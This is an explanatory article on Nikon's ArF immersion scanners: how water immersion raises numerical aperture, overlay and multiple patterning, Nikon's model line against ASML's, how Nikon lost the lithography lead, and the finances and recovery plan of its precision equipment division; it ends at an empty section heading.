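# Nikon's ArF immersion scanners and the company's decline in chip lithography

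## What is an ArF immersion scanner, and what can Nikon's do?

Nikon, the Japanese optics company best known for its cameras, also makes scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It led the world scanner market around 2000. ASML of the Netherlands has since overtaken it by so much that Nikon sold no ArF immersion scanners, its most capable type, in the year to March 2026. Nikon still offers these machines, and almost no other company besides ASML can build them.

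A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, and a factory makes each in much the same way. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and the scanner exposes the film to a pattern of light. A developer dissolves the exposed parts (or, with some resists, the unexposed ones), and etching then cuts into the material only where the resist has gone. The pattern comes from a mask, a quartz plate about 15 cm square. According to *Writing with light*, an illustrated guide from Silicon Almanac, the scanner's lens projects the mask's image onto the wafer at a quarter of its size, in a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, so the machine needs roughly a hundred exposures to fill a 300 mm wafer. During each exposure, the mask and wafer both move past a slit of light, the mask four times as fast, so the lens needs to form a sharp image only across a narrow strip.

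ArF stands for argon fluoride, the gas in a laser that emits deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nm. An ArF immersion scanner has water between the last lens and the wafer, where a dry ArF scanner has air.

Nikon and ASML are the only established suppliers of ArF immersion scanners. Canon, the third long-standing maker of lithography machines, returned to ArF in November 2026 after 24 years, but with a dry scanner (Xin, 2026, *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*). The only newcomer to immersion is a Chinese company. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified it as the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, with output of about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)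 reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Reuters's source expected further testing and judged the machine far from ASML's level.

### How water sharpens the image

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

In a pattern of evenly spaced lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The half-pitch is half that distance, which is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens delivers to the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, chiefly how light strikes the mask and how the resist behaves. Engineers work to lower k₁, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

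That floor comes from diffraction. Fine lines on the mask split the light into separate beams, and the finer the lines, the further apart the beams spread. The lens has to collect at least two of them, because their interference at the wafer recreates the lines. The finest patterns are possible when light hits the mask at a slant, so that the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens. The sines of their angles at the wafer then differ by 2 × NA. Diffraction makes this difference equal to wavelength / pitch, so the smallest pitch is wavelength / (2 × NA), and half of that is 0.25 × wavelength / NA. With any finer pattern, one beam misses the lens and the wafer receives uniform light instead of lines.

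The laser is fixed at 193 nm and k₁ is close to its minimum, so only NA is left to improve. NA is n × sin θ, where n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap under the lens and θ is half the angle of the cone of light. Air has an index of 1 and a sine cannot exceed 1, so a dry scanner's NA is always below 1. The practical limit is about 0.93, because rays at wider angles reflect off the bottom surface of the lens back into the glass. Those rays can pass into purified water, which has an index of 1.44 at this wavelength, according to Nikon's *Immersion lithography technology supports leading-edge semiconductor production*. This raises the limit on NA from 1 to 1.44, and both Nikon and ASML have reached 1.35. Nearly all of the gain comes from the water, because the cone of light is hardly wider than in a dry scanner (about 70 degrees from the vertical, against 67 at an NA of 0.92).

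At a k₁ of 0.266, an NA of 1.35 gives a resolution of 0.266 × 193 / 1.35, or about 38 nm, which is the figure Nikon states for its immersion scanners. At the same k₁, the 0.92 NA of its dry ArF machines would give about 56 nm, but Nikon rates them at 65 nm, which corresponds to a less demanding k₁ of about 0.31. At the k₁ floor of 0.25, an NA of 1.35 would give just under 36 nm. Immersion scanners can therefore improve on 38 nm by only about 2 nm, and finer features require another method.

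### Repeated patterning and overlay

Factories get past the limit by exposing the same layer more than once. Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm, a pitch of 40 nm. An immersion scanner can't print that in one exposure, but it can print every second line, because those lines have a pitch of 80 nm and so a half-pitch of 40 nm. The factory puts the odd lines on one mask and the even lines on another. It prints and etches the first set, thinning the lines along the way, then coats the wafer again and fits the second set into the gaps. Nikon calls this double patterning or, with more masks, multiple patterning.

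Double patterning introduces a new source of error. A single mask fixes the distance between neighbouring lines, but with two masks that distance depends on how precisely the second exposure lands on the first. If the second set of lines in the example falls 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and the chip may fail. This placement error is called overlay. It matters between any two layers of a chip, but with repeated patterning it also causes errors in the width of the features themselves. Cost rises too, since each extra exposure takes up scanner time. In *Latest results from the Nikon NSR-S620 double patterning immersion scanner*, Shibazaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2009) said the scanner had a new design because double patterning needed much better overlay to keep line widths uniform and much higher throughput to stay affordable.

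Makers publish overlay in more than one way, with quite different numbers. Nikon's "single machine overlay" is the error when one scanner prints both layers. Its "mix and match overlay" is the error when a second scanner of the same model prints the second layer. This figure is larger because no two lenses or stages have exactly the same distortions. It is usually more useful to a factory that wants to send each wafer to whichever machine is free. When Nikon (2013) announced its NSR-S622D, it singled out mix and match overlay as critical for multiple patterning. A third measure, on-product overlay, is the error on real chip wafers. It includes distortions that the scanner did not cause, which Nikon Precision, the company's American and European arm, counts as a major part of the total.

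### A wafer's path through a Nikon scanner

Heating, etching and depositing new films all stretch and bend a wafer slightly. The fields printed in earlier layers then no longer sit on a regular grid, and a scanner that followed one would print the next layer out of alignment with them. The problem is worst in chips with three-dimensional structures, where wafers warp more, as Nikon (2023) noted when it announced the NSR-S636E, its current top model.

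Nikon's solution is the inline Alignment Station, a measuring module between the scanner and the machine that coats and develops the wafers. Each coated wafer stops there before it enters the scanner. According to Nikon's *ArF Immersion Scanner* (2024), the data sheet for the S636E, the station measures many points, covering every field on every wafer. It then calculates a "high order" correction, which can follow curved and uneven distortion, and sends it to the scanner. The scanner measures only a few points to calculate the linear correction, which accounts for how far the wafer as a whole has shifted, turned or stretched. It uses both corrections when it exposes each field.

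Nikon moved the dense measurement of each wafer to a separate station because doing it inside the scanner would slow production. At 280 wafers an hour, the scanner has under 13 seconds to handle each wafer and expose its 96 fields. One more second per wafer would cut output to about 260 an hour. The station can measure the next wafer while the scanner exposes the current one. Nikon also sells the station as a standalone product, the Litho Booster, and plans to release a version with about 35% better measurement accuracy in January 2027, according to Nikon's *Litho Booster 1000 Enables Highly Accurate Overlay Correction in Wafer-to-Wafer Bonding Processes*.

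The wafer sits on a fast-moving stage whose position must be measured to within a nanometre or so. Nikon's *The NSR-S635E immersion scanner realizes ultra-high precision and productivity* describes how this works on a slightly older model. Encoders directly above the stage read a fine scale on it, and laser interferometers provide a second measurement. Five microscopes read the alignment marks. A focusing beam as wide as the wafer maps the height of the whole surface in one pass.

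Then the exposure begins, and the wafer moves quickly beneath a small pool of water, which has to stay under the lens without forming bubbles that would spoil the image or leaving droplets that would mark the resist. Nikon claimed its first immersion scanner could manage this at 500 mm a second or faster, in Nikon Precision's *Nikon Announces the World's First Hyper NA Immersion System* (2005). At that speed the mask above travels at two metres a second. The laser also warms the lens, which distorts the image slightly, so Nikon chose lens materials that absorb less heat for the S636E. After development, the factory measures the actual overlay and uses the result to adjust later wafers.

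### The machines since the S620

All of Nikon's immersion scanners since the NSR-S620 share one design, which Nikon calls Streamlign. It consists of the encoder system, the five microscopes with their wide focusing beam, and a modular body, which lets engineers install the machine faster and swap parts on site. The figures below come from Nikon's *Lineup* for the three current models and from its *Products archive* for the others. The S625E's same-machine figure comes from Nikon (2023), the announcement of that model. Overlay figures are upper limits, and throughput figures are lower limits.

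| Model | First sale or announcement | NA | Overlay | Wafers per hour (fields per wafer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S620D | by 2009 | 1.35 | 3 nm, measure unspecified | 180 (125) |
| S621D | January 2012 | 1.35 | 2 nm, measure unspecified | 200 (125) |
| S622D | February 2013 | 1.35 | 2 nm same machine; 3.5 nm machine to machine | 200 (125) |
| S630D | February 2014 | 1.35 | 1.7 nm same machine; 2.5 nm machine to machine | 250 (96) |
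| S631E | between 2014 and 2018 | 1.35 | 1.7 nm same machine; 2.3 nm machine to machine | 250, or 270 with an option (96) |
| S635E | 2018 | 1.35 | 2.1 nm machine to machine | 275 (96) |
| S636E | January 2024 | 1.35 | 2.1 nm machine to machine | 280 (96) |
| S625E | February 2024 | 1.35 | 1.7 nm same machine; 2.5 nm machine to machine | 280 (96) |

All the scanners in the table have the same NA and the same 38 nm resolution. Over fifteen years, Nikon improved their overlay and speed. The throughput column slightly overstates the later machines' gains, because Nikon switched from 125 fields per wafer to 96, and fewer fields take less time. The listed throughput rises by 40% from the S622D to the S625E, but Nikon puts the real gain at about 30%.

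The S636E is at the top of Nikon's range, but its specifications are close to those of the S635E, released six years earlier. Its machine-to-machine overlay is the same and its rated speed is only 2% higher. Nikon still promises 10–15% more output, most of which must come from fewer stoppages, and the Japanese text of the Nikon (2025) catalogue does mention reduced downtime. The S636E also corrects better for warped wafers, which would improve on-product overlay, but Nikon gives no number for that. The S625E costs less to run and is meant for "middle critical" layers, which are a step less demanding than the finest.

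ASML also publishes a machine-to-machine figure, which it calls matched-machine overlay. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 1.3 nm for that model, against 2.1 nm for Nikon's S636E. The gap is wide, since a new model typically gains only a few tenths of a nanometre. ASML states 0.9 nm for a single machine, but Nikon's current specifications for the S636E include no equivalent figure. ASML's newest model, the NXT:2150i, can't be compared directly because ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* describes its overlay only as a 15% on-product improvement over the 2100i. It also lists 5% more throughput.

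Nikon comes closer to ASML on the middle layers. ASML lists a matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm for its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, the same as Nikon's figure for the S625E. ASML's machine is faster, at 330 wafers an hour against 280. However, ASML doesn't state how many fields per wafer that speed assumes, so the difference could be somewhat larger or smaller. All these figures are the makers' own ratings.

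### What immersion can print without EUV

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process a node, such as "28 nm" or "5 nm", though the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. ChinaTechNews.com's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that immersion scanners make 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and can reach 7 nm with repeated ones. Nikon Precision goes further, advertising its immersion scanners as satisfying the requirements of the 5 nm node "and beyond".

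That is fair only in comparison with EUV machines. EUV, or extreme ultraviolet lithography, uses light of 13.5 nm, and only ASML sells the machines. Its standard models have an NA of just 0.33, yet at the same k₁ of 0.266 the formula gives a half-pitch of about 11 nm in one exposure. To match that, an immersion scanner would have to split the pattern across at least four masks. A machine that exposes 280 wafers an hour would then finish 70, and an overlay error of 2.1 nm would be nearly a fifth of the width of a line. Further splitting is optically possible, but each split raises the cost and leaves less room for error.

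Factories with EUV therefore use it for the few finest layers and use immersion and dry machines for the rest. Shilov (2018), in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, described an ASML immersion scanner intended for use alongside EUV machines, with overlay to match the company's EUV model. A Nikon scanner in such a factory would have to align its patterns with layers that an ASML machine had printed, but Nikon's published overlay figures apply only between Nikon machines of the same model.

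## How did Nikon lose the lead to ASML?

ASML passed Nikon in revenue around 2002, about four years before either company sold immersion scanners in volume. Immersion therefore can't explain how ASML took the lead, though it later made ASML dominant.

Counted in machines, ASML took longer to get there. Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* gives these shares of units shipped, from the research firm The Information Network:

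| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon | 41.6% | 27.8% |
| Canon | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| ASML | 22.4% | 57.0% |

These figures only show that ASML overtook Nikon in units sometime between 2001 and 2011. The earlier date comes from *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003), which put ASML at 45%, Nikon at 31% and Canon at 20% in the first half of 2002. Those shares are probably by revenue, since slides from RIETI, the Japanese research institute that published the paper, label what looks like the same series "Total Sales". ASML's share was higher by revenue than by units because it sold few cheap machines, while Canon and Nikon sold many i-line machines, which use a 365 nm mercury lamp and cost about $5 million each. An immersion scanner cost $30 million or more. In 2011, ASML sold 57% of the industry's units and took 81.6% of its revenue.

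### Nikon's rise and ASML's catch-up

Nikon entered chip lithography through a research consortium that the Japanese government and chipmakers set up in 1976. It sold its first stepper in 1980. A stepper, the scanner's predecessor, exposes a whole field at once instead of sweeping a slit of light across it. The American company GCA then had 90% of the market, but Japanese chipmakers were about to take over the memory chip business, and they bought from Nikon. Nikon led the stepper market in Japan by 1983 and in the world by 1990. Until about 1995, Nikon and Canon together held 70–75% of the market.

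ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of the Dutch electronics company Philips, lost money for years and had less than 10% of the market in 1990. Its market share then rose from 14% in 1995 to 30% in 2000, while Nikon's fell from 45% to 36%, by Chuma and Aoshima's figures. Including the sales of SVGL, an American scanner maker that ASML bought, brings ASML's share for 2000 to 37%, one point above Nikon's. ASML therefore did most of its catching up in the 1990s, which machines and decisions from after 2000 cannot explain.

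One popular explanation is that ASML relied on specialist suppliers while Nikon made nearly everything itself. The German optics company Carl Zeiss supplied ASML's lenses, Philips supplied its stages, and ASML's own factory added less than 10% of a machine's value. Proponents say ASML could outsource this much because its machines were modular. Suppliers could develop and test the parts separately, which spread the risk and shortened delivery.

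Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed engineers and managers at all three scanner makers in 2000 and 2001, doubted that outsourcing and modular design explained ASML's success. Zeiss worked exclusively for ASML and exchanged engineers with it, and Philips was so closely involved that the arrangement hardly differed from in-house development. ASML's machines also weren't modular enough to work without long tuning after assembly. ASML needed 4 to 10 days to assemble a machine, 20 to 30 to tune it, and another 20 to 30 at the customer's site. Nikon needed 6 to 10, 40 to 60, and 30 to 50 days for the same steps. Japanese chipmakers told the researchers that ASML no longer had an advantage in delivery time, but these figures suggest that it still did.

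The researchers thought ASML's access to other companies' knowledge mattered more. By the late 1990s, chipmakers were printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light, and the result depended on the resist and the mask as much as on the scanner. ASML put its early machines into IMEC, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and materials companies work on shared projects. A 1999 IMEC project on ArF lithography brought in five resist makers and five chipmakers, including Intel and Texas Instruments. They tested their materials and processes on an ASML scanner, and ASML learned about the scanner's problems from their work.

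Nikon worked with customers one at a time, and the Japanese ones were secretive. An executive at Canon recalled that scanner makers had once known almost nothing about what went on in their customers' clean rooms. In *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, Chuma (2005) counted papers at the field's main conference. ASML, Philips and Zeiss began writing widely with outside companies in the mid-1990s, while most of Nikon's papers had no outside co-authors. This is good evidence that the companies' habits differed, but it doesn't show how many sales Nikon lost as a result.

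Nikon was also losing its older advantage in lenses. Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that Nikon and Canon had the better lenses until the mid-1990s. New interferometers then let all three lens makers precisely measure the errors in a finished lens and trace their causes, and the difference in quality almost disappeared.

### Customers in the wrong places

Nikon's defenders in Japan argued that the company lost share because its main supporters, Japanese chipmakers, lost ground in the 1990s. They believed Nikon's technology was as good as ever and expected its share to recover.

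Chuma tested the idea on yearly data for 1986 to 2003. Nikon's share tended to fall two years after a drop in Japan's share of world chip sales. But from about 1998, when deep-ultraviolet machines began to outsell older types, Nikon's share fell by more than Japan's decline could explain. The estimated extra fall would take a company from 44% of the market to about 35%, close to Nikon's actual fall between 1998 and 1999. Its cause is hard to identify because the variable only marks the years after the change, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that was new in those years. Eighteen yearly figures are also few for a model with three explanatory variables. Still, the result suggests that Nikon's home market was not its only problem.

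Sales by country support the customer explanation more than the regression does. ASML had about half the Taiwanese market from the mid-1990s, helped by Philips's alliance with TSMC, the contract chipmaker. In Japan, it had only a few per cent until 2007, according to Higashikawa's (2013) history of lithography in this period, *半導体 R&D システムのオープン化*. Nikon thus kept its home market for years after it had lost the world lead. Its major customer abroad was Intel, which around 2001 still bought only Japanese machines, mostly Nikon's. Growth came from Taiwan and Korea, where chipmakers invested early in factories for 300 mm wafers. Japanese chipmakers were late to switch, and Higashikawa attributes much of ASML's rise to its success with the new factories.

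### TWINSCAN and the Tandem Stage

ASML had a new machine ready for those factories. It released TWINSCAN, designed for 300 mm wafers, at the end of 2000 and the first ArF version in 2001.

In a scanner with one stage, the lens is idle while the machine reads the wafer's alignment marks and maps its surface. ASML's TWINSCAN has two stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. The stages then swap places. If measuring took 12 seconds and exposure took 24, a single-stage machine would need 36 seconds per wafer and finish 100 an hour. A two-stage machine would need 24 seconds plus the time for the swap, so it could approach 150. It could also use the 12 seconds left after measuring to measure more points without slowing production.

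*Lithography Wars*, a popular history by The Fab, claims that Nikon had no answer to this, but the makers' rated speeds, which Chuma collected, suggest otherwise. In 2001, ASML's ArF TWINSCAN was rated at 93 wafers an hour and Nikon's S305B at 78, a lead of 19% for ASML. Two years later Nikon's S307E was ahead, at 112 to ASML's 103, and in 2004 Nikon's S308F reached 140, while ASML's fastest ArF machine for 300 mm wafers managed 122. Rated speeds leave out breakdowns and maintenance, so they don't show which machine produced more in a real factory. But if TWINSCAN's productivity won customers from Nikon, it probably did so mainly in 2001 and 2002, when the first large orders for 300 mm factories were going out.

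Nikon introduced its own two-stage design, the Tandem Stage, in 2005, but only one of the stages carries wafers. The other holds instruments that calibrate the scanner while the first stage exchanges a finished wafer for a new one. According to Nikon's announcement of the first shipment (2006), these frequent checks stop the machine from drifting and helped bring overlay down to 7 nm. Using a single stage for every exposure also avoids the differences between wafers that a second exposure stage could introduce. However, the wafer has to be measured on the same stage that exposes it, so the scanner can't measure one wafer while exposing another. Nikon's current Alignment Station recovers part of the lost time by measuring the next wafer outside the scanner.

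### Did Nikon bet on 157 nm?

Nikon's papers and announcements from the time don't fit the usual account, which The Fab repeats, that Nikon stuck with a new laser wavelength of 157 nm while ASML committed to water immersion.

In the late 1990s, chipmakers expected to need a successor to 193 nm light by about 2005. The favoured candidates were EUV and electron-beam projection, but both were running late. Intel then pushed for 157 nm, the wavelength of a fluorine laser, and the industry added it to its shared roadmap in 1999. The plan allowed about two years to get from a usable prototype to production, which had taken about ten years for lithography with the first lasers, at 248 nm. Ordinary lens glass absorbs too much light at 157 nm, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, and suppliers struggled to grow crystals that were large and clear enough. In 2001, American researchers found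 that the crystal also bends light differently depending on the light's polarisation, so the lens designers had to start revising their work.

TSMC researcher Burn Lin argued in March 2002 that 193 nm light with water under the lens would do better than 157 nm light in air. Water shortens the 193 nm wavelength to 134 nm, and factories could keep their existing lasers and mask materials.

Nikon was the first scanner maker to discuss water immersion publicly. At a symposium on 157 nm lithography in September 2002, its engineer Soichi Owa presented immersion as an option alongside Nikon's own 157 nm machine. By Higashikawa's account, neither ASML nor Canon brought up immersion there. Lin had drawn the whole wafer sitting in a bath, which would have been very awkward to move at speed. Owa instead proposed "local fill", from an earlier Nikon patent application, in which water fills only the gap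 between the lens and the wafer. Higashikawa credits this proposal with setting the basic design of later immersion scanners, including ASML's.

Intel dropped 157 nm lithography from its plans in May 2003. In July, Nikon (2003) announced joint work on immersion with Tokyo Electron, a leading maker of the machines that coat and develop wafers. By December, Nikon (2003) had finished its feasibility studies and committed to a product. Its engineers Owa and Nagasaka (2004) calculated in *Advantage and feasibility of immersion lithography* that immersion with an NA of 1.05 to 1.23 would perform about as well as dry 157 nm lithography with an NA of 0.85 to 0.93. Immersion could reach an even higher NA, so 157 nm offered little advantage.

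ASML was at least as committed to 157 nm. In April 2003, it announced that it was delivering to IMEC the first full-field 157 nm scanner, a design it had acquired with SVGL (ASML 2003). Higashikawa reports that ASML also had more than ten firm orders for a production model. Even after Intel's decision, InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* carried reports that ASML would continue. Canon was the company that got stuck with the technology. It shipped a 157 nm scanner to a Japanese research consortium in July 2004, when IMEC had already given up on 157 nm, and then had to support the machine for years.

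A better criticism of Nikon is that it spread its effort too widely. In July 2003, it shipped an electron-beam projection machine and said it was also developing immersion, 157 nm and EUV lithography (Nikon, 2003). IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* named electron projection as Nikon's candidate in the race. Nikon was running four programmes while losing market share. But ASML was working on three of the four, so the criticism depends on how much money and how many engineers Nikon committed to the electron-beam machine.

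### The first immersion machines

Although Nikon had the idea of immersion early, ASML got machines to customers first. In October 2003, ASML made its first immersion exposures on a converted dry scanner. It sent a prototype to a research centre in Albany, New York, in August 2004, and over the next few months it shipped improved versions to TSMC, IMEC and Applied Materials. ASML's TWINSCAN scanners suited immersion well because they could measure each wafer dry at one station and expose it wet at the other.

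These early machines mattered because bubbles and droplets caused defects that chipmakers had the inspection equipment to find and scanner makers did not. Every test machine at a customer's site therefore helped ASML and the resist makers find the causes, and they cut the defects a hundredfold in less than a year. Higashikawa suspects that this also locked in sales. Once a factory had adjusted its resist and process to suit one company's scanner, buying from another risked the same trouble again.

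In February 2004, Nikon dropped its plan to release an immersion scanner with an NA of 0.92 in 2005 and promised instead to ship one with an NA of at least 1.0 in the second half of that year (Nikon, 2004). The resulting machine, the NSR-S609B, had an NA of 1.07 and first shipped in January 2006. Nikon called it the world's first production immersion system, but ASML had brought out a production machine in 2005 with an NA of 0.93 that could run wet or dry. ASML's machine offered no better resolution than a good dry scanner, but customers who were nervous about immersion could buy it without depending on the technology.

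The S609B's advantage in NA didn't last. ASML shipped a scanner with an NA of 1.20 in 2006 and had delivered about 25 by the end of the year. ASML took 72.4% of immersion units that year and Nikon 27.6%. Nikon's next model, the NSR-S610C, had an NA of 1.30, but within days of its announcement ASML announced one with 1.35. At equal k₁, the higher NA improves resolution by less than 4%, or about 1.5 nm. Higashikawa thinks the effect on customers was more psychological than practical, since 1.35 was close to the limit for water and Nikon had stopped just short of it.

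Another disadvantage of the S610C was that customers needed mirror-image masks. Above an NA of about 1.1, both companies added mirrors to their lenses. Nikon used three, and an odd number of mirrors flips the image. ASML used an even number, so its customers didn't need mirror-image masks.

The market then collapsed, and sales fell at all three companies in 2009. The strong yen made Nikon's machines more expensive abroad while its Japanese customers were cutting back. ASML gained share in the slump, and by 2011 it had 82% of immersion units to Nikon's 18%.

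### Patents

Nikon also tried to defend its position in court. In the early 2000s it sued ASML in the United States and Japan over seven patents covering techniques that ASML used in TWINSCAN. The US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports, decided against Nikon, and Nikon appealed (Nikon, 2003). The parties settled in September 2004 and licensed patents to each other. ASML and Zeiss paid Nikon $145 million according to Higashikawa, or $147 million according to Chuma, which was about the price of five immersion scanners. In return, ASML could go on selling its machines.

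Nikon sued again in 2017, this time over immersion lithography. The dispute ended in 2019 with a €150 million payment to Nikon and another cross-licence. Nikon's patents earned it money, but neither settlement kept any ASML scanner off the market or brought back Nikon's customers.

### EUV

EUV offered Nikon one more chance to regain the lead. In January 2004, after more than ten years of basic research on the technology, Nikon announced full-scale development and a launch by 2006 (Nikon 2004). It shipped one machine at the end of 2008, then put off further development. In mid-2010 it was promising a model for volume production in 2014 or 2015. ASML shipped three EUV machines in 2011, at an average of $52 million each.

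Some of Nikon's difficulties were political. In the late 1990s, an American consortium led by Intel paid US national laboratories to develop EUV, and it admitted ASML but not Nikon. The US government was already wary of Japanese scanner makers. Higashikawa writes that the US Commerce Department had stopped a partnership between Canon and SVGL in 1994, yet ASML later bought SVGL outright. Exclusion from the consortium must have made EUV harder for Nikon, though Nikon did build an EUV machine. But the exclusion explains little about how Nikon lost the market for the scanners that factories were buying.

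ASML also raised money from its customers. In 2012, Intel bought 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for about $4.8 billion in all, and the three put another $1.7 billion into its research. ASML already had more than 80% of the industry's revenue by then, so this investment came too late to explain Nikon's decline. But it left Nikon with very poor prospects in EUV, because the three companies most likely to buy an EUV machine now owned part of ASML. One of them, Intel, had long been Nikon's most important customer abroad.

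Nikon's exit is hard to date. The Fab's *The strategic monopoly, handed off twice* puts it around 2014, without citing a source. Nikon's public emphasis had shifted by 2013. Its annual customer event that year focused on getting more out of immersion and on moving to 450 mm wafers, according to Nikon's *Immersion Extension and the Transition to 450 mm Highlighted at LithoVision*. Owa told the audience that the larger wafers would be a "key game changer" for lithography, but chipmakers never adopted them.

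## What lithography business does Nikon have left?

Nikon has no EUV machine, so it competes only in older types of lithography, and it mostly sells the simplest machines. The table shows how many chipmaking machines it has sold, including refurbished ones, according to its May results (Nikon, 2026). KrF machines use 248 nm light from a krypton fluoride laser and print coarser patterns than ArF machines.

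| Year to March | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 4 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ArF dry | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| KrF | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| i-line and others | 27 | 23 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 45 | 46 | 28 | 27 | 29 |
| Refurbished, within the total | 18 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in calendar 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*. Nikon's zero is partly due to delays. It had planned to sell three in the year to March 2026, but by November 2025 all three sales had been pushed into the following year, according to Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025). Nikon then expected to sell those three in the following year, along with others still under negotiation. In May 2026 it forecast three in total, so the negotiations had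 not raised the number.

Nikon sold 22 new lithography machines of all types in the year to March 2026, or 4% of a market that it estimates at about 570 machines. Its share by value must be lower, because cheap i-line machines dominate its sales.

### The division's finances

Nikon reports chip lithography as part of its precision equipment division, which also makes lithography machines for display panels. In the year to March 2026, the division's revenue fell 17% to 167.2 billion yen (about $1.1 billion), and it made an operating loss of 4.5 billion yen.

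Write-downs account for the loss. Nikon cut the book value of the division's fixed assets by 5.7 billion yen and of its inventory by 5.5 billion, which means it no longer expects to earn back what it paid for them. Without these and other one-time items, the division would have made a profit of 4.7 billion yen, 70% less than the 15.6 billion it made on the same basis a year earlier. Nikon also took similar write-downs that year, totalling 12.8 billion yen, so calling them one-time costs is questionable.

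Display machines are the healthier side of the division. Nikon sold 32 of them, almost half the world total, and they became more profitable. Nikon blamed the division's lower profit on weak sales of ArF scanners. For the year to March 2027, it expects display sales to fall to 27 machines but extra ArF sales to more than make up for this, lifting the division's revenue to 188 billion yen and its operating profit to 12 billion yen.

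### Income from machines already installed

A scanner can stay in use for decades. In that time, its owner needs spare parts, repairs and engineers to keep it accurate, and may also pay to upgrade it or move it to another factory. In 2023, Nikon put its installed base at 4,000 systems and planned for solid growth in service revenue.

Machines wear out parts faster when they are busy, so Nikon's service revenue can rise even when it sells few new scanners. At the end of October 2026, Nikon raised its forecast of group operating profit for April to September from a loss of 5.5 billion yen to a profit of 9 billion. The first reason listed in its *Notice Regarding the Revision of the Consolidated Financial Forecast* (2026) is higher-than-expected service revenue in precision equipment, due to a strong chip market. US tariff refunds and lower expenses also helped, but Nikon did not say how much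 each contributed. Nikon also raised the division's full-year profit outlook, but the notice does not mention any new scanner orders.

Service can't support the business indefinitely. Nikon sold 59 chip and display machines in the year to March 2026. At that rate, it would take almost 70 years to replace an installed base of 4,000, so the base will shrink as customers retire old machines.

### Dependence on Intel

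Much of the installed base also belongs to one customer. Nikon (2025) told investors in February that its service revenue would depend heavily on how fully "a major customer" used its factories. Nikon refers elsewhere to its "core US customer", which is almost certainly Intel. Intel once accounted for up to 80% of Nikon's ArF orders, according to a Nikkei report cited in TrendForce's *Nikon Targets Panel Packaging With New Lithography System Set for FY27 Launch* (2026).

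In 2023, Nikon was preparing for Intel, its core customer, to increase production. Instead, Intel ran into manufacturing trouble and cut its spending. As a result, Intel ordered fewer new machines, and Nikon earned less from servicing the old ones.

Nikon (2026) reported in its new medium-term plan that the precision equipment division's operating profit fell a total of 92 billion yen short of the original plan over the four years to March 2026. Nikon attributed this partly to lower sales of its largest display machines and partly to lost orders from its core chip customer. It found more business in Japan and the rest of Asia, but not enough to replace those orders.

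### The recovery plan

Yasuhiro Ohmura, who became chief executive in April 2026, has a background in Nikon's chip equipment business. His plan ranks ArF immersion and packaging lithography above the company's two other priorities, cinema cameras and large metal 3D printers. It aims to raise the precision equipment division's revenue to 290 billion yen by the year to March 2031, 54% more than the forecast for the year to March 2027. Operating profit would rise from 12 billion yen to 33 billion. Ohmura told Jiji Press, in *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business* (2026), that Nikon would spend 360 billion yen on growth during the plan, a large part of it on chip lithography.

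About two-thirds of the planned revenue growth has to come by the year to March 2029, when the division is due to reach 255 billion yen. Nikon's next immersion scanner will have barely started selling by then, if at all, so the company is relying on its current machines. ASML's immersion scanners cost about $82.5 million each on average, or 12.8 billion yen at the exchange rate in Nikon's plan. Selling five more immersion scanners a year at that price would bring in almost all the extra revenue needed to reach the 2029 target, though Nikon would need to sell more at the lower prices it intends to charge. It sold 11 immersion scanners in the year to March 2024.

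Nikon reported in its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) that several major chipmakers had made more specific inquiries, mainly about the S636E immersion scanner and a new dry model. Ohmura told Nikkei that talks with chipmakers in the United States and Asia were close to producing purchase orders. But in the same month as the Q&A, Nikon still forecast only three immersion scanner sales by March 2027.

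### The S333F and Canon's return

Nikon expects sales of dry ArF scanners to increase the most in the near term, from three to seven. Its new dry ArF model, the NSR-S333F, uses the platform of the S636E with an improved version of the lens system from an older dry scanner, according to Nikon's *Introducing the NSR-S333F ArF Scanner* (2025). Sharing a platform should save Nikon some development work and let the two models use many of the same parts. Nikon claims the S333F had the best overlay of any dry ArF scanner announced by September 2025.

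Nikon began taking orders for the S333F in October 2025. It planned the first deliveries for the second half of 2026 but shipped the first machine by the beginning of May. A dry scanner can't print a chip's finest layers, but a chip also has many coarser ones. Nikon is offering the S333F to makers of logic chips, memory and image sensors.

Canon's return to dry ArF in November 2026 gives those customers another choice besides Nikon and ASML. It is badly timed for Nikon, which had only just started delivering the S333F. Canon already sells KrF and i-line machines, so it can approach chipmakers who know its equipment, but it will need time to show that the new scanner works reliably in their factories. The scanner therefore probably threatens Nikon's sales in later years more than the seven sales forecast for the year to March 2027.

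### A new immersion scanner

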